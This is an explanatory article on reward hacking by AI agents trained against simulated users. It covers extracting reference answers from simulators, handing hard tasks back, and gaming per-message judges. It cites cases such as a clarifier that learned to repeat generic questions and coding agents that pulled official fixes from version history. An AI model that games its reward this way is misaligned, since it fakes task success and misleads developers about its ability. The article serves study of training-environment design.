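# When AI agents pass the hard part of a task back to the user to earn reward

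## What counts as passing the work back to the user

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Companies build agents to repair software, change flight bookings and gather research. In many of these jobs the agent can ask the user questions, and often it should, because people leave details out of their requests. But a question can also hand the user part of the work the agent was supposed to do, which is called offloading. Agents can learn to offload during training, where a second language model usually plays the user, with instructions that contain the missing details and sometimes the whole solution.

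### Training against a simulated user

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score (the reward), and the training program changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make what it did in the better attempts more likely. The grader is typically a program, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people from AI labs and environment-building startups for a post by the research organisation Epoch AI. For a coding task, it might run unit tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. A reward that depends only on whether the final result passes such a check is called an outcome reward.

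"Better" is relative here. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn 1, and the other six fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies each attempt's advantage equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote, including its questions, and leaves the user's replies out of the update.

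A program can run tests at any hour, but a conversation needs someone to reply. Recorded conversations are a poor substitute. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user's intent and constraints can shift during the exchange, which a fixed dataset cannot fully capture. Hiring people to reply seems impractical at the scale of training. Sun and colleagues trained for 200 updates with a batch size of 64, which makes at least 12,800 attempts, or eight times as many if the batch counts tasks rather than attempts.

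Developers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and answers the agent's messages. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which a prompt gives the model a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes for another size, and a way of behaving, such as being concise. Hidden information is anything about the task that is in the simulator's prompt but that the agent does not have. It may be as little as a single preference or as much as the full reference answer.

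Agents ask the user questions through tool calls. In UserVille, the environment that Sun and colleagues built, the agent has ordinary tools for searching code or documents and another named ask_user, which takes a question and returns the reply the way a search tool returns a result. Qian and colleagues use a similar interface, whose three operations are talking to the user, searching, and submitting an answer. To give the agent something worth asking about, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite each precise bug report as a vague one, while the simulator kept the precise version. The rewriting cut the average length from 193.8 words to 11.4.

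A well-known environment of this kind is τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. Each simulated customer has a private instruction. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent sees neither this instruction nor the expected result. It has a policy document and tools that read and change the shop's database. When the simulator sends a stop signal, a program checks that the database matches the one correct end state and that the agent's messages contain any required figures. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on the steps the agent took, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn the 1 after issuing a return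 without the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

τ-bench began as a test of finished agents. Qian and colleagues turned it into a training ground, with 500 tasks to train on and 165 for testing. Its maintainers have also extended it, most recently as τ³-bench in March 2026, by the account in systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*.

### A broken import and five messages

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that "date import breaks for some customers". Only the user knows which date format those customers use. The agent can find the faulty function by reading the code, and writing the fix is its job. The agent's reward depends on tests it cannot see. The simulator playing the user has the full bug report in its prompt and, if the environment was built carelessly, the corrected code too.

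| Message from the agent | Who can settle it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Which format do the failing files use?" | Only the user | Clarifying question |
| "Which function is at fault?" | The agent, by reading the code | Work transfer |
| "What should the corrected code be?" | The agent; this is the task itself | Answer extraction |
| "Anything else I should know?" | Nobody in particular; it names no missing fact | Generic question |
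| "I could not find the cause. Please ask a developer to look." | The agent, by continuing to work | Handing back |

Work transfer, answer extraction and handing back are the forms of offloading. They differ from a clarifying question in who is in a position to know the answer, and the wording is a bad guide to that. "Which function is at fault?" is short and specific, but it can hand the debugging to the user. *InfoPO* (2026), a paper on rewarding agents for informative questions, separates "targeted clarifications", which ask for at least one item on a predefined list of task-relevant fields (such as an order ID or email address), from "generic open questions" such as "Could you tell me more?". A check like that would catch "Anything else I should know?", but it would catch "Which function is at fault?" only if the faulty function was not on the list.

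The line between work transfer and answer extraction depends on the task. In the coding task on which Sun and colleagues trained their agent, the graded output was the list of functions that needed changing, so an agent that asks the user for the faulty function is asking for the entire answer.

Generic questions are also hard to classify, because asking one doesn't by itself hand over any work. In an example exchange from Yao and colleagues, the agent confirms a changed reservation and asks whether it can help with anything else, and the simulated customer replies that it also wants to cancel another flight. That isn't offloading. But if the simulator has the corrected code in its prompt and tends to be helpful, the same question can lead it to give the agent the fix. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that a model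 learning to ask questions tends to hack its reward when the simulator reveals the goal even in response to generic ones. A generic question therefore has to be judged by the reply it draws and what the agent does with that reply.

### Reward hacking or poor service

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said of environments that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". By this standard, offloading is reward hacking if the environment rewarded the agent for work it was meant to do and did not do.

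Suppose the agent asks for the corrected code, the simulator recites it, and the agent pastes it in and passes the tests. This is reward hacking, because the agent has earned a reward of 1 for pasting. Now suppose the agent asks which function is at fault, the simulator says it doesn't know, and the agent then reads the code, finds the function and repairs it. This is only poor service, because the agent wasted the user's time but did the work. If the simulator does name the function and the agent writes the fix itself, the case is mixed. In an environment meant to teach agents both to find and to fix faults, the agent has earned full reward for half the job, which is reward hacking on a smaller scale. None of this requires the agent to intend a trick, because the training update strengthens whatever behavior came before the reward.

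Handing work back to the user normally earns no reward because the tests still fail, and in those cases it is only poor service. But a grader can reward it by accident. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on τ-bench. On the tasks it passes, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, and the grader doesn't require any particular text from the agent. The idle agent therefore gets the same reward as a competent one that reads the policy and explains to the customer why nothing can change. The idle agent was used to test the benchmark, so the result shows that this reward is available, but not that any trained model has learned to exploit it.

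An agent can also drift towards asking more questions without being rewarded for it. Sun and colleagues trained one version of their agent without their usual penalty for questions that burden the user. This version asked more and more such questions as training went on, and they call it "lazy and unfocused". It scored 53.35 out of 100 for locating the right functions, against 56.26 for the agent trained with the penalty. On average, the extra questions did not improve its score, which looks more like poor service than reward hacking, although some of them may have.

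### Hard cases

Some users know the code better than the agent does. If the person reporting a broken import also wrote the import module, she can name the faulty function in seconds, and an agent that spends half an hour searching for it arguably serves her worse than one that asks. UserVille includes a simulated "professional" who can answer technical questions and an "amateur" who answers only simple ones. In deployment, it seems right to let the professional help. In training, though, the reward is supposed to build a skill that the agent will need when the next user is an amateur, and that purpose stays the same whatever the current user knows. If the environment's designers want agents to learn when to consult an expert, they can make that part of the task, and then asking is legitimate.

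Other users want to decide each step. UserVille has a user who prefers at least three questions, one who wants none, and one who wants the agent to try by itself first and ask only when it is stuck. A user might well want to choose whether the repaired import should reject an ambiguous date or guess at it. Asking about that preference is a clarifying question, even though the answer shapes the fix. An agent that offers two working options and asks the user to pick one is leaving them a decision that is theirs to make, whereas an agent that asks the user for the code is also passing back the work.

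A user's approval does not always mean the agent has done its job. In one τ-bench failure, a customer wanted to exchange two items but authorised the exchange of only one, unaware that the shop's rules allow a single exchange call. The other item was never exchanged. Yao and colleagues think it realistic that customers "(rightfully) do not know complex domain policies". Knowing the policy was the agent's job, even though the customer had approved the exchange.

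Some tasks require the user to do something. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, adds a telecom setting where the user has their own tools and the agent must guide the user through using them. Similarly, in the broken import example, asking the user to send one of the failing files makes work for the user, but nobody else has the file. User effort is therefore a weak sign of offloading, and whether the agent could have done the work itself matters more.

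In practice, the hard case to classify is a fair question whose answer reveals more than the agent asked for. Sun and colleagues show a run in which the agent, working on a confusing error in a time-series library, tried repeatedly to reproduce the problem and failed. It then asked which sequence of operations had triggered the error, which only the user could know. The simulated user gave the sequence, but also explained which internal setting caused the failure and why it made the validation step fail. The agent then implemented the correct fix. Its question was a clarifying one by any reasonable standard, but the reply included part of the diagnosis, and the outcome reward doesn't measure how much of the success belongs to the agent.

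### When the user does not have the answer

A user who reports that "date import breaks for some customers" may work in customer support and never have opened the code. Such a user can't tell the agent which function is faulty, so an agent that learned to depend on that answer gets stuck. The training score also gives the developer an inflated estimate of the agent's ability, because it counted tasks that the simulated user had solved.

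Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much a cooperative simulator can inflate an agent's success rate in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and kept the agent the same throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. They attribute this "easy mode" to simulators that volunteer everything at the start and keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. The 14-point gap is for the most generous simulators. With four models specially tuned to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people, apparently because those models played their roles badly. The study also involved no training, so the gap does not measure offloading. The gap might well grow once an agent trains against such a simulator, since Lin and Tomlin expect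 reinforcement learning to exploit any unrealistic feature of the simulated user, including being more cooperative than people would be.

Real users are sometimes easier for an agent to work with than simulated ones. Qian and colleagues report that their trained models could do better with people than with simulators because people naturally offered guidance. Such results depend heavily on what the people know. Sun and colleagues tested their agent with 33 participants who had programming experience. The screen showed each participant the full problem description and the reference fix, so they could have answered even "What should the corrected code be?". Participants still complained that the agent repeated itself when they could not supply a detail it had asked for.

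## Why training can favour asking over solving

Reinforcement learning makes a model do more of whatever earned it above-average reward. In the broken-import example, the agent can earn the reward by finding and repairing the fault, or by getting the corrected code from the simulated user. Asking for the code becomes the better-paid option when four things are true at once:

- the simulator has the answer among its hidden information;
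- the simulator will state the answer when the agent asks;
- the grader does not see where the answer came from;
- asking costs the agent less than it gains.

If any one of these conditions is removed, the agent no longer gains reward by extracting the answer from the simulated user. The simulator cannot give away the fix if it has only the bug report or is set up not to discuss code. A grader that read the conversation could withhold the reward when the agent pasted in the user's answer, and a large enough penalty for questions would make solving the task earn more reward than asking.

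Builders have a sensible reason to put answers into simulators, because a simulator can't reply accurately using information it doesn't have. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, train a coding model on programming problems with details removed or contradicted, and their simulator replies from the original specification. This is fairly safe because the agent still has to write the code. If a builder also includes the reference solution, the simulator has to withhold it, and agents can learn phrasings that draw out extra hints, which *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls user-simulator hacking.

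The clearest examples of graders rewarding copied solutions come from tasks with no user. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that found reference solutions in their environments. On one task from the Django web framework, the model used a version-control command to retrieve the official fix from the project's history, then changed the function to match. On another, it copied a finished implementation from a build folder. The researchers responded by deleting the history and the spare copies. If a simulated user has the corrected code in its prompt, the agent can likewise get the solution by asking for it.

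Outcome scores can also hide how much an agent asks. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) compares two scripted policies in a two-agent task. One policy queries for hidden information in every episode, and the other queries only when the information would change the decision. In the reported results, both policies earned a perfect team score in all three versions of the task, although the selective policy never queried in one of them.

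### Eight attempts at one repair

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the date import, and GRPO compares them as a group. Two attempts ask for the corrected code, receive it and pass the tests. The other six work alone, and one of them passes. The three passing attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.48. These numbers and all the worked figures below are illustrative, not measured.

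| Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two ask for the code and pass | 1 | (1 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ +1.29 |
| One works alone and passes | 1 | +1.29 |
| Five work alone and fail | 0 | (0 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ −0.77 |

The agent that solved the problem gets the same credit as the two that asked for the answer and pasted it. But asking worked every time and working alone usually failed, so the average advantage is +1.29 for asking and about −0.43 for working alone.

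In general, for pass/fail rewards, if p is the share of attempts that pass, each pass gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025) derives this formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives a short proof. The formula applies when the group has at least one pass and one failure, and when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the group size. Software that divides by one less than the group size would give +1.21 and −0.72 here, which changes nothing important.

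Because training credits the whole attempt, including any questions, an agent that asks "What should the corrected code be?" becomes more likely to ask it again whenever the attempt passes. Training would also reinforce a pointless question if the agent asked one on the way to a real solution.

### How asking spreads

A toy model gives a feel for the speed. Let x be the share of attempts that ask, and suppose training can change only x, while the success rate of working alone stays at one in six. A simple policy-gradient update then moves the log-odds of asking by

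step size × x(1 − x) × (average advantage of asking − average advantage of working alone)

With x at 0.25 and a step size of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.32 and the share of attempts that ask rises from 25% to about 32%. Repeating the calculation gives a share of about half after three updates and 90% after nine. With a smaller step size the share rises more slowly, but asking still becomes the dominant behaviour.

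As more attempts ask and pass, training penalises honest solo attempts that fail more heavily. Suppose that six of the eight attempts now ask and pass, while the two that work alone fail. The mean is 0.75, so each asking attempt gets only +0.58, while each failed solo attempt gets −1.73. Once all eight ask and pass, they earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal and nothing brings the agent back to working alone.

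The toy model is too pessimistic in one respect. It holds solo ability fixed, whereas the real update also rewards the solo attempt that passed, and so teaches the agent something about repairing imports. Mroueh's analysis makes the opposite assumption, that training can raise or lower the probability of each complete output separately. Under that assumption the best policy after a round of training satisfies

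new probability of an output ∝ its original probability × exp(its advantage / β)

where β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The advantage depends only on whether the output passed, so every pass grows by the same factor, however the agent came by it. In the group of eight, two passes in three came from asking, and that proportion would stay the same. As the success rate approached 100%, asking would rise from 25% of attempts to about 67%, and solving alone from 12.5% to about 33%.

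Mroueh also proves that, under mild conditions, repeated rounds of training settle at a higher success rate than the original model's. "Success" there means a reward of 1, so the guarantee applies equally whether the model solves the task or gets the answer from the user. The proof assumes pass/fail rewards, an original success rate above zero, an exact optimum in every round, and no clipping, which usually limits the size of an update. It also covers only single outputs with no user replying, so applying it to conversations is an approximation. The toy model is probably more accurate for hard tasks, because asking for the code takes one short message, which a model can easily learn to send more often, while a correct repair takes many steps that all have to go right.

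Asking can spread from one task to another, since "What should the corrected code be?" fits almost any repair task. The best evidence for this comes from other exploits. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as a grader that accepts a test function written by the model being trained. The paper fitted a model of the training process in which rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. For unseen training set-ups, this model predicted the typical step at which half of all attempts would be hacks, with an error of about 11%. The paper also found that training on easy problems first could make that step come earlier. Its tentative explanation is that correct solutions are rarer on the hard problems left for later, and so compete weakly with the hacks.

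More attempts per problem could help an agent learn to ask for the answer sooner, because training can reward a behaviour only after the agent has tried it. If the agent asks in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts includes at least one request about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 does so about 47% of the time.

Even when the four conditions make extraction increase reward, an agent may never learn it, because the agent first has to try it by chance. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a question-answering model with a simulator given the user's intended meaning. Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked questions. After training with a reward for the final answer alone, it still asked about only 8.7% of the ambiguous queries, although asking should have helped, because it had produced few useful questions to reinforce. When Li and colleagues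 removed their bonus for asking, the model often wrote a question and then answered it without waiting for the user.

### Why a flat price does not separate the questions

If every question carries the same penalty, a penalty large enough to stop the agent from asking for the corrected code can also stop it from asking useful clarifying questions. Asking for the corrected code raises the agent's chance of success from 0.17 to 1, a gain of 0.83. On a second task, the user wants a report exported "in the usual format", and only the user knows which format that is. The agent always fails if it guesses and succeeds 70% of the time if it asks, a gain of 0.70.

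| Price per question | Asking for the corrected code (0.17 without asking) | Asking which format (0 without asking) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90: pays | 0.60: pays |
| 0.75 | 0.25: pays | −0.05: does not pay |
| 0.90 | 0.10: does not pay | −0.20: does not pay |

Any penalty for asking that is high enough to stop the agent from handing the hard part to the user also stops it from asking the clarifying question. A penalty between 0.70 and 0.83 stops the useful question but still lets the agent gain reward by handing over the hard part, which is the opposite of what the builder wanted.

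More generally, let q be the agent's success rate alone on the first task and s its success rate after a clarifying question on the second. A fixed penalty for asking can deter extraction on the first task without deterring the clarifying question on the second only if s is greater than 1 − q. If q is 0.8 and s is 0.7, extraction gains just 0.2, so any penalty between 0.2 and 0.7 would work. A fixed penalty can therefore work on tasks the agent has nearly mastered, but it fails on hard ones, where the agent has the most to learn.

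Even that assumes the agent extracts on one task and clarifies on the other. If the simulator also has the finished report, the agent could ask for that instead of the format. Both questions carry the same penalty, but getting the finished report gives a success of 1 instead of 0.7, so extraction is better whatever the penalty is.

GRPO's normalisation further weakens a small penalty for asking, unless the penalty is the only difference between attempts. With a penalty of 0.10 per question in the original group of eight, asking still gets an average advantage of +1.21, against −0.40 for working alone. If all eight attempts pass and two of them asked, those two get −1.73 and the others +0.58, whether the penalty was 0.10 or 0.01. A small flat penalty therefore works well for removing questions on tasks the agent can already solve, but is nearly useless against extraction on tasks it can't.

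This argument assumes that one question is enough, that success rates stay fixed while the agent chooses, and that the simulator always returns a working answer. An unreliable simulator would make extraction less attractive. The argument also doesn't apply when the penalty for asking depends on the question. Sun and colleagues, for example, base the penalty on how much effort a question demands of the user.

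A subtler way to penalize questions is to set a budget. Rajput and Vogelstein set a target for the average number of questions per task, and the training program raises the penalty per question when the agent exceeds the target and lowers it when the agent stays below. The program counts each question separately, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by putting several in one message. With a target of 0.75 questions, the trained model asked less often than the untrained one, and its test pass rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher. Models trained with targets of 0 and 0.25 did worse than the untrained model.

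The bad results at low targets fit the flat-penalty argument, since every problem in the dataset had a defect that a question might resolve. The good result at a target of 0.75 is also consistent with it. The simulator answered from a specification, so there may have been little to extract, and ordinary practice at coding explains part of the gain. The penalty adjusts, but at any given moment it is still the same for every question. If the simulator did have solutions, an agent limited to a few questions would do best to use them where they gain the most reward, which in the example above means extracting the solution.

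### What theorists have proved about paying for information

Well before language models could question users, researchers studied agents that accept a penalty in exchange for information. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that sees its reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty. The paper reports that calculating the information's value is intractable even in a multi-armed bandit, a problem where the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, so it uses rules of thumb. A follow-up, *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), gives an example in which the agent must take certain steps whatever it decides. Learning the rewards for those steps can't improve its decision, so it should accept the penalty only where its choice matters.

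*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns to rely less on outside information. The agent can measure the state of its environment or use its own estimate, and it is trained to maximise reward after a deduction for each measurement. As its estimator improves during training, it shifts from measuring to estimating. A coding agent may not shift away from asking users in the same way, because pasting in an answer gives it little practice at finding the next one.

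*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper about agents that remember user preferences, models the reliability of the user's reply. The agent chooses between two interpretations, each question carries a fixed penalty κ, and the reply is wrong with probability ε. An agent that always asks and follows the reply loses κ + ε on average, so it beats an agent that never asks whenever κ + ε is less than the non-asking agent's error rate. The theorem assumes that the reply's errors are independent of what the agent already knew, and the paper declines to treat it as evidence about how accurate real clarification is. If a simulator recites a reference solution, ε is close to zero. An agent that fails 83% of the time alone should then ask at any penalty up to about 0.83, the figure from the flat-price example.

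*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that a language-model assistant can apply while it works, without training. The agent imagines the replies a question might draw and estimates how well it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering, is better than that of acting at once. The paper shows that, before this penalty is subtracted, the expected result of asking is never worse than that of acting at once, provided the agent considers enough possible actions. Without the penalty, the agent therefore never has a reason not to ask.

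Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model also lets the user correct the agent after it acts, and a correction gives the agent information just as an answer does. An agent penalised only for questions might therefore submit a bad draft and wait for the simulated user to fix it. The researchers penalise corrections as well.

These results concern how valuable information is, but they don't consider whether the agent should have found it itself. The corrected code is very valuable, so by their standards an agent that gets it from the user for a penalty of a tenth of a point has made an excellent decision. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains assistants to adapt to whatever penalties they receive as input. This lets a developer choose how freely an assistant asks, but a penalty alone still doesn't determine which questions are legitimate.

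### Paying agents to ask

Because models often guess when they should ask, some researchers reward them for asking. Li and colleagues add 0.30 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtract 0.30 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous one or asks about a clear one. The bonus raised the rate of asking about ambiguous queries from 17% to 87%. It also raised the rate for clear queries from 4% to 26%, despite the penalty.

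The bonus depends on whether the query was ambiguous, not on what the model asked. In the smaller model, a version trained with this bonus but no reward for the content of the question learned to ask roughly as often as the full version, but its score on the queries where it asked a question fell to nearly zero. To distinguish useful questions from useless ones, a reward has to depend on the question or the reply.

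A flat credit for asking is riskier still. Suppose a hard task defeats all eight attempts, and one of them earned 0.10 for asking "Anything else I should know?". That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rest get −0.38. The useless question receives about twice the credit that a real solution earned in the first example, and a credit of 0.01 would have done the same. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which dampens the effect only for very small credits.)

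### When giving up pays

If an agent attempts a task in full, it succeeds with probability p, and it earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average reward for trying is therefore p. If handing the task back to the user earns a reward a, the agent does better on average by handing it back whenever a is greater than p.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for solving a task, 0 for failing, and a = 0.3 for handing it back to the user. Half the training tasks are easy, with a probability of success p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1. An agent that attempts every task earns 0.5 on average, while one that hands back only the hard tasks earns 0.6. Handing back the hard tasks raises the agent's average reward but lowers the share of tasks it solves from 50% to 45%.

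The loss can be larger over a whole training run, because the threshold treats p as fixed but training is supposed to raise it. If the agent learns to hand those hard tasks back while its success rate p is still 0.1, it stops practising them, even though practice might have raised p to 0.6.

Sometimes a builder wants the agent to stop, since a wrong repair to the date import could corrupt customers' records. A penalty for wrong answers encourages the agent to hand the task back even when doing so earns nothing. If a correct answer earns 1, handing back earns a, and a failed attempt loses k, the agent gains by handing back whenever its chance of success, p, is below (a + k)/(1 + k). With a at 0 and k at 0.5, it gains by handing back any task it expects to solve less than a third of the time. The formula assumes that the agent can judge its own chances, which a model early in training may do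 badly.

Builders can also accidentally reward agents for not attempting a task. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the time. An agent that can't tell which requests it should refuse would therefore get more reward by doing nothing if it solved fewer than 38% of the tasks when it tried.

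## Cases in which agents learned to exploit a simulated user

Researchers have published few cases of an agent exploiting a simulated user during training. The most direct account comes from Deng and colleagues, whose model learned to repeat generic questions because repeating them drew out more of a simulated customer's hidden goal. Less direct evidence includes false wins in guessing games, an agent whose skill depended on which simulator it interacted with, and a claim about leaky simulators that has little published support.

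### A clarifier that kept asking for more

Deng and colleagues split τ-bench tasks between two models. The agent uses tools to work with the shop's or airline's database. After each tool call, a second model, the clarifier, reads the history and either asks the simulated customer one question or stays silent. It is instructed to ask about the customer's intent and not about anything the tools could look up, which in principle prevents it from passing the agent's work to the customer. Only the clarifier, a small model (Qwen3-1.7B), was trained. At each of 2,676 points in recorded conversations, it wrote a group of candidate questions, the simulator answered each one, and the training algorithm (DAPO, a relative of GRPO) compared the results.

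The reward does not depend on whether the agent completes the task. It measures how much the exchange helps a model predict the customer's true goal:

reward = (1/L) × log P(goal | history, question, reply) − (1/L) × log P(goal | history)

The goal is τ-bench's private instruction for that customer, rewritten as plain text, and L is its length in tokens. P is the probability the clarifier model itself assigns to that text, token by token. Dividing by L stops goals from producing larger rewards just because they are longer. If the clarifier outputs nothing, the two terms are equal and the reward is 0.

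In one example, Olivia Lopez wants to exchange her sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10, using a particular gift card. Before the clarifier asks anything, the average log-probability of a token in her goal is −3.26. If it asks whether she still wants the grey pair, she says yes, the average falls to −3.32 and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she names the gift card, the average rises to −2.62 and the reward is +0.65. The payment question thus raises the probability of a typical token from about 3.8% to 7.3%.

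The weakness is that the reward depends on what the reply contains, regardless of how much thought went into the question. Even in the good example, Olivia's reply repeats the colour, material and size of both pairs along with the gift card, and the question earns credit for all of it under the formula.

In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier against a cooperative simulator prompted to reveal information gradually. When the clarifier asked whether the customer would like to provide any additional information, the simulator tended to respond by revealing the next part of its goal. This generic question can work in any conversation and again on the next turn, whereas a question about payment can draw out the payment method only once, and only if the clarifier has detected that it is missing. Deng and colleagues report that the clarifier "quickly converges to a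 degenerate policy" of repeating generic questions.

All four conditions for extraction to raise reward were present, since questions carried no penalty and the simulator released the text that the reward measured. The clarifier extracted the customer's goal, which only the customer could supply, rather than a finished solution. It avoided the work of deciding what to ask. Its questions earned high rewards, unlike the extra questions of the UserVille agent trained without an effort penalty.

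Deng and colleagues published no measurements of the hacked run, such as a reward curve, the share of generic questions or a test score. They write that the strategy failed in more complex scenarios and produced unnatural loops of dialogue. Their explanation, that the simulator was too cooperative, fits the formula well, but it is an inference because there is no published comparison in which only the simulator changed.

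Their remedy was a stricter simulator for training. If the clarifier asks "Anything else?", the strict customer replies "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked". These replies reveal none of the goal, so the reward should be close to zero or slightly negative, as it was when Olivia confirmed her sneakers. Asking nothing then earns at least as much reward as a generic question, while a specific question about a missing detail still earns a reward. The strict prompt also has the customer reply "Who are you talking to?" if the clarifier sends placeholder text from a template instead of a question. That rule suggests that the small model had sometimes sent such text and received a useful answer, although the paper doesn't describe such a run.

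The final results with an 8-billion-parameter agent were as follows:

| Clarifier | Average success rate | Clarifier calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained with the strict simulator | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Deng and colleagues then paired the trained clarifier with five agents. Their average success rate was 27.3%, compared with 23.6% without a clarifier. These averages weight the airline and retail sets equally, although the retail set is more than twice as large. With the clarifier, a typical agent completed roughly two more retail tasks and three more airline tasks.

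These numbers show that the finished clarifier was useful, but they don't isolate the effect of the strict simulator, because neither comparison includes the hacked clarifier. The fall from 4.2 calls to 1.3 is between an untrained clarifier and a trained one, and the rise from 23.6% to 27.3% is between no clarifier and a trained one. However, the tests used the cooperative simulator, where generic questions would still have drawn out information. A clarifier that depended on repeating them would probably have needed more than 1.3 calls per task, which is mild evidence that the remedy worked.

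### Guessing games in which the simulator knows the secret

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on ten kinds of games and puzzles that require gathering information. In "guess my city", the agent has 20 questions to identify another player's home city. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, plays that player and has the city's name in its prompt, so the agent could get the answer by asking for it.

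The agent's prompt tells it not to ask directly for the city or country, and the simulator's prompt tells it not to reveal either name "under any circumstances". But the simulator also has instructions to give useful clues and be as informative as possible, which conflict with keeping the names secret. Training used 500 cities, and identifying one takes about nine perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, since 2⁹ is 512. A leaked city name gives the agent the same information in one reply.

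The training method would make such a slip more harmful. The model plays each game many times, and Tajwar and colleagues pair the attempt that wins in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. They then train the model to behave more as it did in the better attempt. If an agent asked for the city's name on its first turn, got it, and repeated it on its second, that attempt would almost certainly be the fastest win for that city. Unless a filter removed the attempt, training would teach the model to play that way.

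Tajwar and colleagues observed simulators awarding false wins. In a game of twenty questions, the simulator sometimes output "Goal reached" although the agent had not guessed the secret topic. In a murder-mystery game, the prompt instructs the simulator to output the same phrase after any final accusation, correct or not. The researchers therefore added a second model to judge whether each win is genuine before using it in training. For twenty questions, they also use a program that accepts only "yes", "no" or "Goal reached" from the simulator, and they discard the game if five attempts in a row produce something else.

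The judge for "guess my city" is also GPT-4o-mini. It checks that the agent has named the right city and did not ask directly for the name, and must answer either "valid" or "not valid". The example prompt in the paper shows the judge only one message from the agent, even though the second check looks like protection against extraction.

Suppose the agent asks for the city's name in its third message, the simulator reveals it, and the agent guesses correctly in its fourth. The judge labels the third message "not valid" because the agent has not guessed the city yet, and it would label a fair question about the local food the same way. The fourth message contains a correct guess and no forbidden question, so the judge labels it "valid" and the attempt passes the filter. Because the judge evaluates one message at a time, it can catch a direct request only if the agent makes it in the same message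 as the guess.

The published prompt has this gap, but the prompt alone does not show how often agents used it. A judge that reads the whole conversation, including the simulator's replies, could close the gap. Using GPT-4o-mini to check GPT-4o-mini is another weakness because the two roles may make the same mistakes.

The customer-service game from the same paper is closer to the broken date import, because the simulator has the solution in its prompt. In one task, a refrigerator is beeping and not cooling properly because a door is slightly open. The simulated customer is instructed not to reveal the cause, but to say whether a suggested fix works. The sample message for the judge asks about the temperature settings and whether the doors are closed properly. An agent could extend this tactic by listing a dozen possible causes in one message and waiting for the customer to confirm one. That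 message would probably pass, since the judge is instructed to check only whether the agent suggested the correct solution. The simulator would then have done the diagnosis without breaking its rule against volunteering the answer.

### An agent that learned one simulator too well

*LOGIGEN* tests how predictable a simulated user should be by varying its temperature, a setting that controls how widely a language model samples when choosing each word. At a temperature of 0.1, the model gives nearly the same reply each time, while at 1.0 its replies vary more. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent on customer-service tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, once with the user at each temperature. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, first with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user and then with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

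To calculate the reward, a program counts the rows that differ between the agent's database and the target. An attempt fully succeeds when none differ. Partial progress can earn part of the reward, so if a task requires four new rows, each correct one is worth 0.25. Actions that break a company rule incur a penalty. The simulated customer's approval does not affect the score.

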